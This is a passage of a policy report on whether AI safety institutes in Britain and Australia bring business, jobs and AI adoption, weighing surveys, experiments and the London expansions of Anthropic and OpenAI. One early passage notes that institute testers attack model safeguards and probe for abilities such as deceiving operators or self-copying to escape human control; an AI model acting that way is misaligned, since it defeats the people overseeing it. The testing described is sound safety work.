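# Do AI safety institutes attract business, and should AI safety and economic development be separate aims?

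## What is an AI safety institute, and what would count as attracting business?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The British government founded the first one in November 2023, after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. It became the model for similar bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

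Governments set up AI safety institutes to understand the dangers of AI. Some politicians and campaigners also argue that an institute brings companies, jobs and tax revenue to the country that pays for it. This claim is hard to judge as it is usually stated, because "attracting business" can mean several different things, and a company that arrives after an institute opens might have come anyway.

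### What the British institute does

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the new body's mission as to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its three jobs are to evaluate AI systems, research AI safety, and pass information between developers, governments, academics and the public.

Evaluation is the best known of these. The institute's staff obtain a model, often before its public release (pre-deployment testing), and try to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The founding paper listed four areas to start with. Testers would check whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could manipulate people or discriminate against them. They would also attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and look for abilities that might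 let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without help. The department argued that the state has to do some of this work, because testing for threats to national security requires knowledge that governments keep secret.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable AI models), announced a model called Mythos. It withheld the model from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

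The institute's research is less visible and may be used more widely. Its staff built Inspect, free software for running evaluations that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Staff also advise ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the institute was helping to plan the government's response to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then, more than 100 technical specialists worked at the institute and were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

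### What it cannot do

According to the founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and does not declare systems safe after testing them. If its staff find something alarming, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot stop the release.

They also cannot demand the model in the first place. Pre-deployment access rests on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. Britain had no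 law to counter the request. The Trump administration later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Westminster is still debating whether the institute should continue this way. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the public testers disagree about a risk. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has rejected a law requiring independent tests, arguing that Britain could lose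 access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. Yet in October the government tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads as giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems.

An AI safety institute that cannot order companies to do anything is unlikely to deter companies from coming, but it also gives them no legal reason to come.

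### What it is not

A regulator has the powers that the institute lacks. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene after finding harm. The European Union's AI Office is the closest to a hybrid, since it both evaluates models and enforces the EU's AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* compared the main members of the international network in 2024 and found that only the AI Office had regulatory powers.

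An industrial development agency exists to get firms to start, grow or relocate. In Britain much of that work falls to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes the department as supporting firms from basic research through to expansion, with links to the state's investment bodies. Its officials succeed when companies invest. The same reorganisation moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute can succeed even in a year when no AI company invests, because it succeeds when the government understands a risk it would otherwise have missed.

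A private assurance firm resembles the institute in that its staff also test AI systems. AI assurance means paid services and tools that measure, check or certify whether an AI system works as intended and is safe. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) counts a wide range of technology, from tools that give outsiders controlled access to parts of a model to digital identities for AI agents. Assurance firms and the institute differ in who pays and who chooses the work. A hospital can hire an assurance firm to check a diagnostic system, whereas the institute picks its own subjects and concentrates on the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help such firms become trusted suppliers, but concede that this would require a political decision to widen its mandate.

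### Four outcomes under one name

The UK government had economic hopes for its institute from the start. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute would make the UK a global hub for safety research and help bring advanced AI into wider use. Neither is the same as a company opening an office there, and people who talk about an institute attracting business tend to conflate at least four results.

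The most visible way of attracting business is for a frontier developer to open or enlarge an office in the country, because ministers can announce it and anyone can count the jobs. But a developer can give an institute's testers access to a model from another continent, so a close working relationship with the institute doesn't prove that the developer employs people locally.

An institute might also lead new firms to start selling tests and audits. These firms would mostly be separate from the frontier developers, probably smaller, and with different customers. An institute might help them by training people who later leave to found firms, or by giving away tools like Inspect that would be expensive to build. It might also hurt them by offering for free the services they hoped to sell.

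Ordinary firms might also adopt AI sooner. An insurer that distrusts AI might buy it a year earlier because public experts have examined the underlying model. *Guardrails for growth*, a paper by MPs, similarly argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. No AI company has to move for this to happen. British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter notes, so the insurer would become more productive, while part of what it pays would go to a supplier abroad.

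Last, the treasury may collect more tax, though this depends only loosely on the other three. A new office brings in income tax on its salaries from the first month, but corporation tax only if the company makes a taxable profit in the country, which a research office may not do for years.

Economists often measure business activity by gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the value of what they buy in to produce it. A testing firm that bills its clients £1 million a year and spends £300,000 of that on computing and subcontractors has a GVA of £700,000. Wages and profits come out of that £700,000, and the treasury takes part of them in tax. Quoting the firm's turnover, or even its GVA, as the government's return therefore overstates the return.

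### Jobs that would have come anyway

Suppose a company adds 100 jobs in a city with an institute, and the mayor credits the institute with all of them. To check the claim, one has to ask how many jobs the company would have added without the institute if everything else (the universities, the wages, the tax reliefs) had stayed the same. Additionality is the share of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy. If the company would have added 80 jobs anyway, additionality is 20 per cent.

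Now suppose that 10 of those 20 posts go to people who leave similar jobs in the same city, and that their old employers do not replace them. This is displacement, where a policy only moves activity from one firm, place or use to another. The net gain is 10 jobs, a tenth of the mayor's figure.

The answer depends on the assumptions. There is less displacement if the old employers find replacements among people who were out of work. If the recruits come from another British city, the mayor can fairly count them as a gain, but the national treasury cannot. Counting jobs can also understate a gain. If each of the 10 people who changed employer produced £70,000 of GVA a year in the old job and produces £90,000 in the new one, the economy is £200,000 a year better off although the number of jobs has not changed. For adoption, the gain depends on how much sooner it happens. If a bank would have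 bought an AI system in 2028 but buys it in 2027 because of the institute, the institute can be credited with one year of benefit, since the later years would have come anyway.

An institute's own jobs are real, but taxpayers fund them, so they are part of its cost and not evidence that it attracts business. Some may even draw people away from industry. The AI Security Institute lists senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its staff, and nearby private firms can no longer employ the good engineers who join a public body.

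### What evidence could settle it

Researchers cannot observe the same country both with and without an institute, so they have to infer the outcome they cannot see. Four kinds of evidence offer some help.

Evidence about the timing of decisions is the easiest to collect. It is most useful for ruling out a link, since an institute cannot have caused a company to open an office it had committed to before anyone proposed the institute. An office that opens afterwards is much weaker evidence that the institute attracted it. Britain's institute was founded during a worldwide AI boom, alongside a major summit and shortly after the announcement of a new national supercomputer, and any of these could have attracted a company. Causation may also run the other way, because a government with a large AI industry has more reason to found an institute and more experts to staff it.

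The reasons companies give for their choices are also direct evidence, but a press release about a new office is partly a courtesy to the host government, and praise for a public body is easy to give. Documents from before the decision, in which managers compare one city with another, would be much stronger evidence, but they seldom become public. A company's reason for working with an institute may also differ from its reason for opening an office nearby. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, which is a reason to send it models but is little evidence of where they would put an office.

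Comparing countries can control for the worldwide AI boom by showing whether AI companies expanded more where there was an institute. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in just ten countries besides Britain, and these countries differ in language, wages, visa rules, energy prices and market size. The institutes also share their work. If a firm in a country without an institute can read the British findings and run the British software, the comparison will miss any good the British institute did there.

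Finally, the history of older public bodies that test, measure or license things can reveal slow effects that a body founded in 2023 has not had time to produce. Some of these bodies have decades of records and careful studies of the firms around them. How far the findings apply to an AI safety institute depends on how similar the bodies are, including in their legal powers. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, has compared independent testing of AI with safety assessment in aviation and medicines, according to Business Quarter. But a drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug, and may well keep staff nearby for that purpose. Britain's AI institute has no such legal power, so a frontier developer can sell its model in the country without ever speaking to the institute.

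## Why do some people expect a safety institute to pay for itself?

Some people argue that an AI safety institute repays its cost by bringing in business, jobs, faster AI adoption or tax revenue. Much of this argument comes from Australia, where the government announced an institute in November 2025 and opened it in June 2026. Campaigners used the argument to ask for an institute, and an MP has since used it to ask for a bigger one.

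### The argument from Australia

An early example is Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). The Australian policy organisation asked the federal treasury for an institute costing between A$8 million and A$50 million a year. Its case rested partly on the dangers of AI, but it also expected an economic return. It argued that Australians worry about AI more than people in any other nation, so an institute that reassured them would speed up adoption. It also wanted Australian firms to use the country's experience in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity to sell AI assurance to a world market that it expected to reach $276 billion by 2030.

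Good Ancestors puts the cost of an institute at between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the yearly benefit from faster adoption. Those percentages appear to come from dividing the cost by everything AI might add to the Australian economy. Good Ancestors cites estimates of A$45 billion to A$600 billion for the total annual value of AI adoption by 2030. A$8 million is about 0.001 per cent of the highest estimate, and A$50 million is about 0.1 per cent of the lowest. The comparison shows that an institute costs little relative to the value of AI. Showing that it pays for itself would also require an estimate of how much of that value depends on the institute, which Good Ancestors' summary of its submission does not give.

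Kate Chaney, a member of the Australian parliament, asked for A$100 million a year for the country's AI safety institute in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026). The government had promised A$30 million over four years. She argues in the full article, on the website Pearls and Irritations, that testing, validation and compliance work "tend to cluster around jurisdictions with strong institutions and credible oversight". She also expects a large institute to attract leading researchers and to stop politicians from regulating out of ignorance. Her main evidence is Britain, whose institute she credits with giving the country "enormous credibility and business opportunities in AI". She has found in conversations with frontier developers that they respect the British institute, but she does not name a company that invested in Britain because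 of it.

The Australian government makes the broader argument that safety policy as a whole, including the institute, helps the economy. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech of July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, called safety and innovation partners. He said that the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI was a shortage of trust, ahead of any shortage of talent, capital or energy. He had made a similar point when the institute opened on 2 June, warning that low trust could slow both adoption and investment, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Unlike Chaney, Charlton does not present the institute as an investment with its own return.

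Other Australian organisations have also linked AI safety to economic opportunity. In *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), ATSE, Australia's academy of technology and engineering, noted that it had recommended an institute in a blueprint for AI investment. Minderoo's *AI Roundtable Outcome Report* describes a future in which Australia is a "supplier of trusted systems, standards and safety services" to other countries.

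Between them, these advocates suggest four ways an institute might pay for itself. It might attract testing firms, attract employers who want to hire its staff, make the public more willing to use AI, or save the country from bad regulation. Each of these depends on several steps succeeding in sequence.

### Testing firms cluster near the institute

Suppose Australia gave its institute A$100 million a year. On Chaney's account, the institute would do work that AI companies respect, and Australia would gain a reputation for credible oversight. Companies that needed a system tested would then look for testers in Australia. Private firms would set up there to meet the demand and later export their services.

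The premise most likely to be wrong is that a good reputation for testing determines where the testers work. Someone testing a language model may need only an account and an internet connection. Charlton said that the Australian institute was testing frontier models in its first month, although the large developers build their models overseas. Private testers in California could likewise test an Australian bank's chatbot remotely.

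Compliance work may be more local, because it depends on local law. But firms mostly pay for compliance when a law requires it. In *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, Chaney (2025) wanted the institute to have no regulatory powers of its own, so she is expecting an advisory body to attract business that mostly comes from regulation.

### Skilled staff draw employers

An institute hires specialists, some from abroad, and trains others. After a few years, some leave to found companies or look for private-sector jobs. Employers who want people with these skills then open offices in the country.

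Some evidence suggests that an institute can recruit. Chaney's 2025 paper credits Britain's competitive salaries with helping to make the country a hub of expertise. Charlton said the Australian team included people who had worked at the British institute and at Google DeepMind. In a survey reported by Cyber Daily, 67.9 per cent of respondents said the chance to make strong international connections would attract them, or people like them, to the Australian institute.

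It is much less certain that employers will follow. A company in San Francisco can hire an Australian researcher and move them there, and Australian taxpayers would then have paid to train a foreign company's staff. The institute may also be too small to attract companies. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year, including overheads, A$30 million over four years pays for about 30 people, and few companies would open an office to be near 30 people who already have jobs. If the institute spent nothing on computing, Chaney's A$100 million a year would pay for up to 400 people, a more substantial pool of talent.

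### Public trust speeds adoption

Charlton's version of the argument relies mostly on trust. In it, an institute tests AI systems, the public hears about this and trusts AI more, and people and firms then adopt AI sooner and become more productive. The premise most likely to fail is that the public will notice the institute and treat its existence as a reason to use AI.

Advocates assign a high economic value to trust. *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, another Good Ancestors publication, claims a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust" and cites the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. The number seems to be the ratio of the Tech Council's forecast for fast adoption to its forecast for slow adoption. Good Ancestors reports this gap in its budget submission as a difference of 156 per cent. Prices, skills and computing capacity also affect how fast a country adopts AI, so trust can explain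 only part of the gap.

Surveys make the mechanism look strong. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. In a survey led by Noetel, 90 per cent said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand AI's risks, according to the campaign press release *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025).

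This last figure is useful because it concerns an institute, while most surveys ask about laws. But people easily agree that a new public body would be reassuring when the question mentions no cost or alternative. Someone who would trust AI slightly more also counts the same as someone who would trust it much more, and neither has said that they would use AI more.

The Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank in Canberra, did ask about use in a survey of more than 2,300 Australians (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). Seventy per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. Nearly half said they were open to using AI but were waiting for safeguards.

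These are people's predictions about their own behaviour, and many Australians already use AI without trusting it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that half of Australians use AI regularly even though trust is low. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults, in which 58 per cent said they used AI tools. More than half of those users thought AI was arriving too fast. Distrust may still limit how much people use AI or what they use it for.

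Gillespie has also found that people who think the safeguards are adequate are much more likely to trust AI and accept its use, she told Government News (*Mandate for stronger AI regulation*). This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already like AI may assume the safeguards are adequate.

The reasons people give for avoiding AI are also a poor match for an institute's work. When Noetel asked what stops people from using AI, 57 per cent chose privacy and 32 per cent chose distrust of the companies that make it. Checking whether a model can help build a biological weapon is unlikely to reassure someone who fears that a chatbot will leak their medical history. Chaney wants the Australian institute to watch for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones, which would strengthen the trust argument. Noetel wants its leader to concentrate on frontier AI,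 which may be better for safety but would leave the most common worry to other parts of government.

### What happens in experiments

A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems. Researchers show people two imaginary products with randomly assigned features and ask which one they would choose. After thousands of choices, the researchers can calculate how much each feature adds to the chance that people choose a product, averaged over all the other features. They can then infer how much people care about certification without asking them directly.

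In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine they had a rash. Each person compared six pairs of clinic visits in which an AI system would make the first diagnosis. Some systems had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices. Others had a certificate from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, or from a local hospital.

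Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a similar study of 1,919 American job seekers, who each made eight choices between AI systems for screening applicants. Some of these systems had undergone an independent audit for bias.

| Feature | Added chance that people choose the system (percentage points) | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
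| FDA approval | 11.1 | Bracic and colleagues |
| Mayo Clinic certificate | 11.1 | Bracic and colleagues |
| Local hospital certificate | 7.8 | Bracic and colleagues |
| Clinician present | 18.4 | Bracic and colleagues |
| Diagnoses better than a specialist's, compared with worse than a general practitioner's | 32.5 | Bracic and colleagues |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 | Wang and colleagues |
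| Human makes the final decision | 27.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 | Wang and colleagues |

In both experiments, outside checks made people more willing to accept AI. The checks had less effect than involving a person, and much less than a large improvement in the system itself. The Mayo Clinic's certificate increased acceptance as much as the FDA's approval, so a trusted reputation may matter more than legal power. That is encouraging for a safety institute, which has no legal power but could build a reputation.

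Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a study in which 340 American patients judged labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval was one of four pieces of information that increased trust in the device and willingness to use it, with odds ratios between 1.47 and 1.73. An odds ratio of 1.73 raises a 50 per cent chance of a favourable answer to about 63 per cent. Information about how the maker would audit the device for faults had less influence. But every label described some kind of auditing, so the experiment did not test how patients would react to a label without it.

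All three groups of researchers tested hypothetical choices, and none studied a safety institute. The FDA approves individual products, and a patient can check whether a device is approved. But the British institute does not declare any system safe, so a patient or job applicant has no certificate to check.

Vaguer reassurance seems to have less effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an online experiment in Belgium in which Kleizen and colleagues gave citizens general information about ethical AI in government. The information had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy, both of which were better predicted by their existing views on privacy and government. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy"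 made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent but did not significantly change people's judgements of particular driving scenarios.

Research on whether labels in general increase trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews some of it and reports that seals on shopping websites have increased users' trust, while a 2024 experiment with AI certification labels found no effect. One explanation in the review is that a label helps only when people already find a product fairly untrustworthy, and adds nothing once their trust passes a certain point.

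An institute's reports are probably more like the general information in the Belgian experiment than like FDA approval. A government could change that by having the institute certify products, but the institute would then be a different kind of body and would share the blame when a certified product failed.

### Firms may react differently from consumers

Much of the gain from adopting AI depends on managers, who decide whether their firms buy it. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, argued that most Australian businesses want to use AI responsibly, but that being unsure how has discouraged many from investing. Practical guidance from a safety institute would give them confidence.

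The closest experiment gives reason for caution. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than a thousand American managers and gave randomly chosen groups information about AI regulation; Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* gives the details. One group read about a possible general law on AI, another about the agency that regulates their industry, a third about existing law on liability and discrimination, and a fourth about data privacy rules like California's. Across the whole sample, managers planned to use AI in an average of about 3.4 business processes in the following year. All four kinds of information reduced managers' intention to adopt AI. Managers also attached more importance to safety, as a regulator would want, and the trade-off was sharper in small firms.

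*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) had reported this experiment's results by September 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when few managers had used an AI system that could write. The experiment also concerned laws, which can cost a firm money, whereas an institute that offers free guidance imposes no penalty. The Brookings article suggests that outside examinations of AI systems might reduce managers' uncertainty, and the Sydney researchers expect much the same of an institute, but the experiment didn't test that idea.

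### Has the public heard of its institute?

An institute cannot reassure people who do not know about it. In January 2026, two months after the Australian government announced its institute, Safe AI Campaign asked 2,010 adults whether they had heard of recent announcements about the institute or the National AI Plan, the government's AI strategy. Only 9 per cent had. The share was 17 per cent among people under 30 and 2 per cent among those over 60. Because one question covered both announcements, the share who knew about the institute may have been smaller.

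When the pollsters described the institute, 57 per cent thought it would be effective, though most of those chose "somewhat effective". Almost as many, 54 per cent, thought the National AI Plan would be effective, so the answers may partly reflect goodwill towards any government effort on AI.

If hearing of the institute had as much effect as FDA approval, which is a generous assumption, everyone who had heard of it would be 11 percentage points more likely to choose an AI product. With 9 per cent awareness, the effect across the whole population would be about one percentage point. Awareness has probably risen since the institute opened in June, and the British public may know its older institute better. Even so, the 90 per cent who told pollsters that an institute would increase their trust were reacting to a description that few people would otherwise have come across.

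An institute could also build trust without being widely known. An insurer might buy AI sooner because its risk officers have read the institute's findings. This is the most plausible form of the trust argument, because risk officers have a reason to read technical reports and the authority to act on them. The experiments above did not test it, because the only managers in them read about laws rather than an institute's findings.

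### Expert advice prevents clumsy regulation

Chaney's last mechanism is technical advice to government. Politicians who lack technical knowledge err on the side of caution when a technology frightens them, and may "inadvertently crush a huge industry". With an institute's advice, they can tell serious risks from imaginary ones and write narrower rules, so firms keep investing.

Her 2025 paper suggests how this would work. An institute might find that an AI tool for assessing loan applications discriminates against some borrowers, and then help existing regulators decide what to do. Without that help, a worried parliament might ban AI from lending altogether, including the tools that treat borrowers fairly.

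The premise most likely to fail is that governments without expert advice regulate too much. According to Noetel, Australia had no institute when the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". In Noetel's survey, 74 per cent of people worried that the government would regulate too little. Charlton explained in *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation* that ministers also considered and rejected a central AI authority. They chose to rely on existing regulators and set up the institute to help make that approach work. The institute's advice cannot have caused this restraint, because the restraint came before the institute.

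Good advice can also lead to more regulation. If an institute finds that a model gives real help to someone building a weapon, ministers have a stronger reason to legislate. Describing the government's approach at the AI Safety Forum, Charlton said, "That is not fewer rules. That is faster rules". Faster rules may help firms that are waiting to learn what the law will require, but that is a different benefit from the one Chaney describes.

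The best evidence for Chaney's claim would be a documented case of a government removing part of a draft rule after its institute advised against it. Neither Chaney nor Charlton cites one. The Australian institute was about a month old when Charlton spoke at the forum, so it had had little time to influence any rules. Britain's is older, but when the business secretary rejected compulsory tests, the stated reason was access to foreign technology, not the institute's advice. Such a case may still exist, since advice to ministers often stays private.

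Saving AI companies money by dropping testing rules conflicts with the hope of building a testing industry. Private testers get much of their work from rules that require AI companies to have their systems checked. If an institute persuades ministers to drop such a rule, the testing firms that were supposed to cluster around the institute lose customers.

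## Have safety institutes brought AI developers to a country?

The best evidence that an institute can attract a frontier developer comes from London. In April 2026, Anthropic leased 158,000 square feet of offices at One Triton Square. It had about 200 staff in the city and wanted room for about 800. As part of the expansion, it promised to work more closely with the AI Security Institute, according to CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026).

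Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, explained the move by first saying that "Europe's largest businesses and fastest-growing startups are choosing Claude", the company's AI model. She also said that Britain had an "exceptional pool of AI talent" and "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety".

### The case for crediting the institute

Anthropic describes its mission as getting the world safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, and some of its researchers do much the same work as the institute's testers. Working together is easier in the same city, especially when some of the work involves secrets.

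The company also had close ties to the British government. It signed a memorandum with ministers in February 2025 and later won a contract to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. When it announced that project, Anthropic said it worked closely with the institute to test its models. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the government founded the institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, according to AI News (2026). The institute published its assessment of Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, in the same week that Anthropic announced the new office (WIRED, *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*). Anthropic is probably more likely than other developers to pay to be near an institute.

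But White did not name the institute, and by "institutions" she could equally have meant universities, banks or ministries. Her job is to sell Claude in Britain, Ireland, the Nordic countries, the Benelux countries and Israel, according to Anthropic's (2025) announcement of its Paris and Munich offices. Her customers probably like to hear that their supplier takes safety seriously. Anthropic also presented its closer work with the institute as part of the expansion, not the reason for it. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had good reason to credit the institute, which her department ran at the time, but she called the move a vote of confidence in "British expertise and vision", according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.

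It is also too early to count 800 jobs, because Anthropic's expansion is still a plan. Meta once leased the same building, never moved in, and paid £149 million in 2023 to get out of the lease. Anthropic may well fill the space, and CoStar News notes that Anthropic leased much more space than 800 people need.

### A quarrel with Washington

Anthropic had another reason to look abroad. In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told the company to stop forbidding the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. AI News reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge temporarily blocked the label in March.

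*Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (Shah, 2026) reports that British officials drew up proposals for Anthropic ranging from a bigger London office to a second listing on the London Stock Exchange. The office of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, supported the proposals. According to AI News, the government was presenting Britain to Anthropic as a country that treated the company's ethical limits as an asset and regulated AI companies less tightly than the European Union. The institute helps the government make that case, because it lets ministers say that they take safety seriously without imposing any rules.

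The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic announced the new office in mid-April, but officials planned to put their proposals to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May. The two sides may have talked informally before the announcement. Still, companies usually take months to find and negotiate an office of this size, so Anthropic may have started looking before it fell out with the Pentagon.

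Anthropic was also looking for space elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reported in December that the company wanted about 25,000 square feet in Dublin. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Seeks New Manhattan Office Space in NYC Expansion* (2026) reported in January that it wanted between 250,000 and 450,000 square feet in Manhattan. Even the lower Manhattan figure is more than one and a half times the size of the London lease.

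### Customers and neighbours

Sales explain much of this growth. By November 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, and the company had tripled its staff there. A company growing at that rate could easily need a London office four times as big within a couple of years, with or without an institute. Anthropic cited European demand when it announced more than 100 new jobs, mostly in Dublin and London, and gave a similar reason, demand from customers worldwide, when it opened its first Asian office, in Tokyo. In London, White said that interest from British chief executives had been "significant" in the days before the announcement, as banks waited for access to Mythos.

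London also has people to hire. Google has had a base in King's Cross since it bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind now employs around 2,000 people in Britain, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Anthropic's new office is close to DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, several British AI companies and University College London. Geraint Rees, the university's vice-provost, said in March that the cluster "didn't emerge from a planning document" but formed because researchers and companies wanted to be near each other.

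Companies with much less reason to care about the institute are also expanding in London. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) lists Salesforce, the data company Databricks, the coding-tool maker Cursor and the video company Runway among those adding staff or space. AI firms leased 565,000 square feet in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024. The institute was open throughout this period, so its existence alone is a poor explanation for the jump in 2026. American law firms have also been taking more London offices (Voase, *Anthropic, OpenAI splurge on London office space in leasing wave*), an expansion that no one attributes to an AI institute.

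Customers and recruits are therefore enough to explain the expansion. The institute may have had a small influence, most plausibly on which teams Anthropic puts in London, because a safety researcher who often meets the government's testers is more useful there than in Munich. That might account for dozens of jobs, but hardly for most of the 600 that Anthropic has room to add.

Britain will also gain fewer jobs overall than the American companies create there, because some of the people they hire would otherwise have worked for other British employers. Constantin reports that the American companies are bidding up the pay of people British startups want to hire.

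### OpenAI expanded too

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it expanded in London at almost the same time, and the Pentagon had not blacklisted it. On 26 February 2026, it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. It had only about 30 researchers in the city, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026). In April, it took a permanent 544-seat office in King's Cross, which it expects to open in 2027. At the time, it employed about 200 people in London across all its teams (RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*).

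Phoebe Thacker, who leads the London site, gave reasons very similar to White's. She praised the depth of British talent, said that more businesses, developers and institutions in the country were using AI, and mentioned Britain's role in shaping how AI is "developed safely". OpenAI also said its London researchers would work on evaluation and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), the parts of its research closest to the institute's work.

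Like Anthropic, OpenAI already had an agreement with the government. It had promised to share more technical information with the institute and, alongside that agreement, confirmed that it intended to grow in Britain. But the agreement also covered data centres and other infrastructure, so it is hard to say that the testing brought the jobs. The institute is only one of the things a government will discuss when it wants a company to invest.

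The Pentagon dispute cannot explain why OpenAI grew in London. Anthropic would probably have expanded there without it too, since both companies expanded within weeks of each other and said similar things about talent and customers. The dispute may have made Anthropic's new office bigger. Anthropic planned for four times its existing London staff and OpenAI for about 2.7 times, but the companies differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to any one cause.

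### Who came first?

The institute did not bring Google DeepMind to London, since Google had bought the company nine years before the government founded the institute. It probably did not bring OpenAI either. OpenAI (2023) announced its London office, its first outside the United States, on 28 June 2023, four months before the institute existed. OpenAI cited the city's "exceptional talent pool" and technology companies. The institute grew out of a government taskforce that was already at work that summer. OpenAI said it wanted to collaborate with policymakers but did not mention the taskforce.

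The Decoder's *OpenAI opens first international office in London* suggested another attraction, that London was near European policymakers but outside the European Union, which was preparing its AI Act. But by mid-September OpenAI was also planning an office in Dublin, inside the EU, and had advertised nine jobs there, according to IAPP's *OpenAI to open EU office* (2023). Binding laws can create local jobs, and one of the nine, for a privacy programme manager, probably existed because OpenAI has to obey the EU's strict law on personal data.

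WIRED dates Anthropic's first London office to 2023 but does not give the month, so the office may have opened before or after the institute. At least two of the three best-known developers had chosen London before the institute opened, so it could only have affected how much those two grew there later.

### Offices in countries with and without an institute

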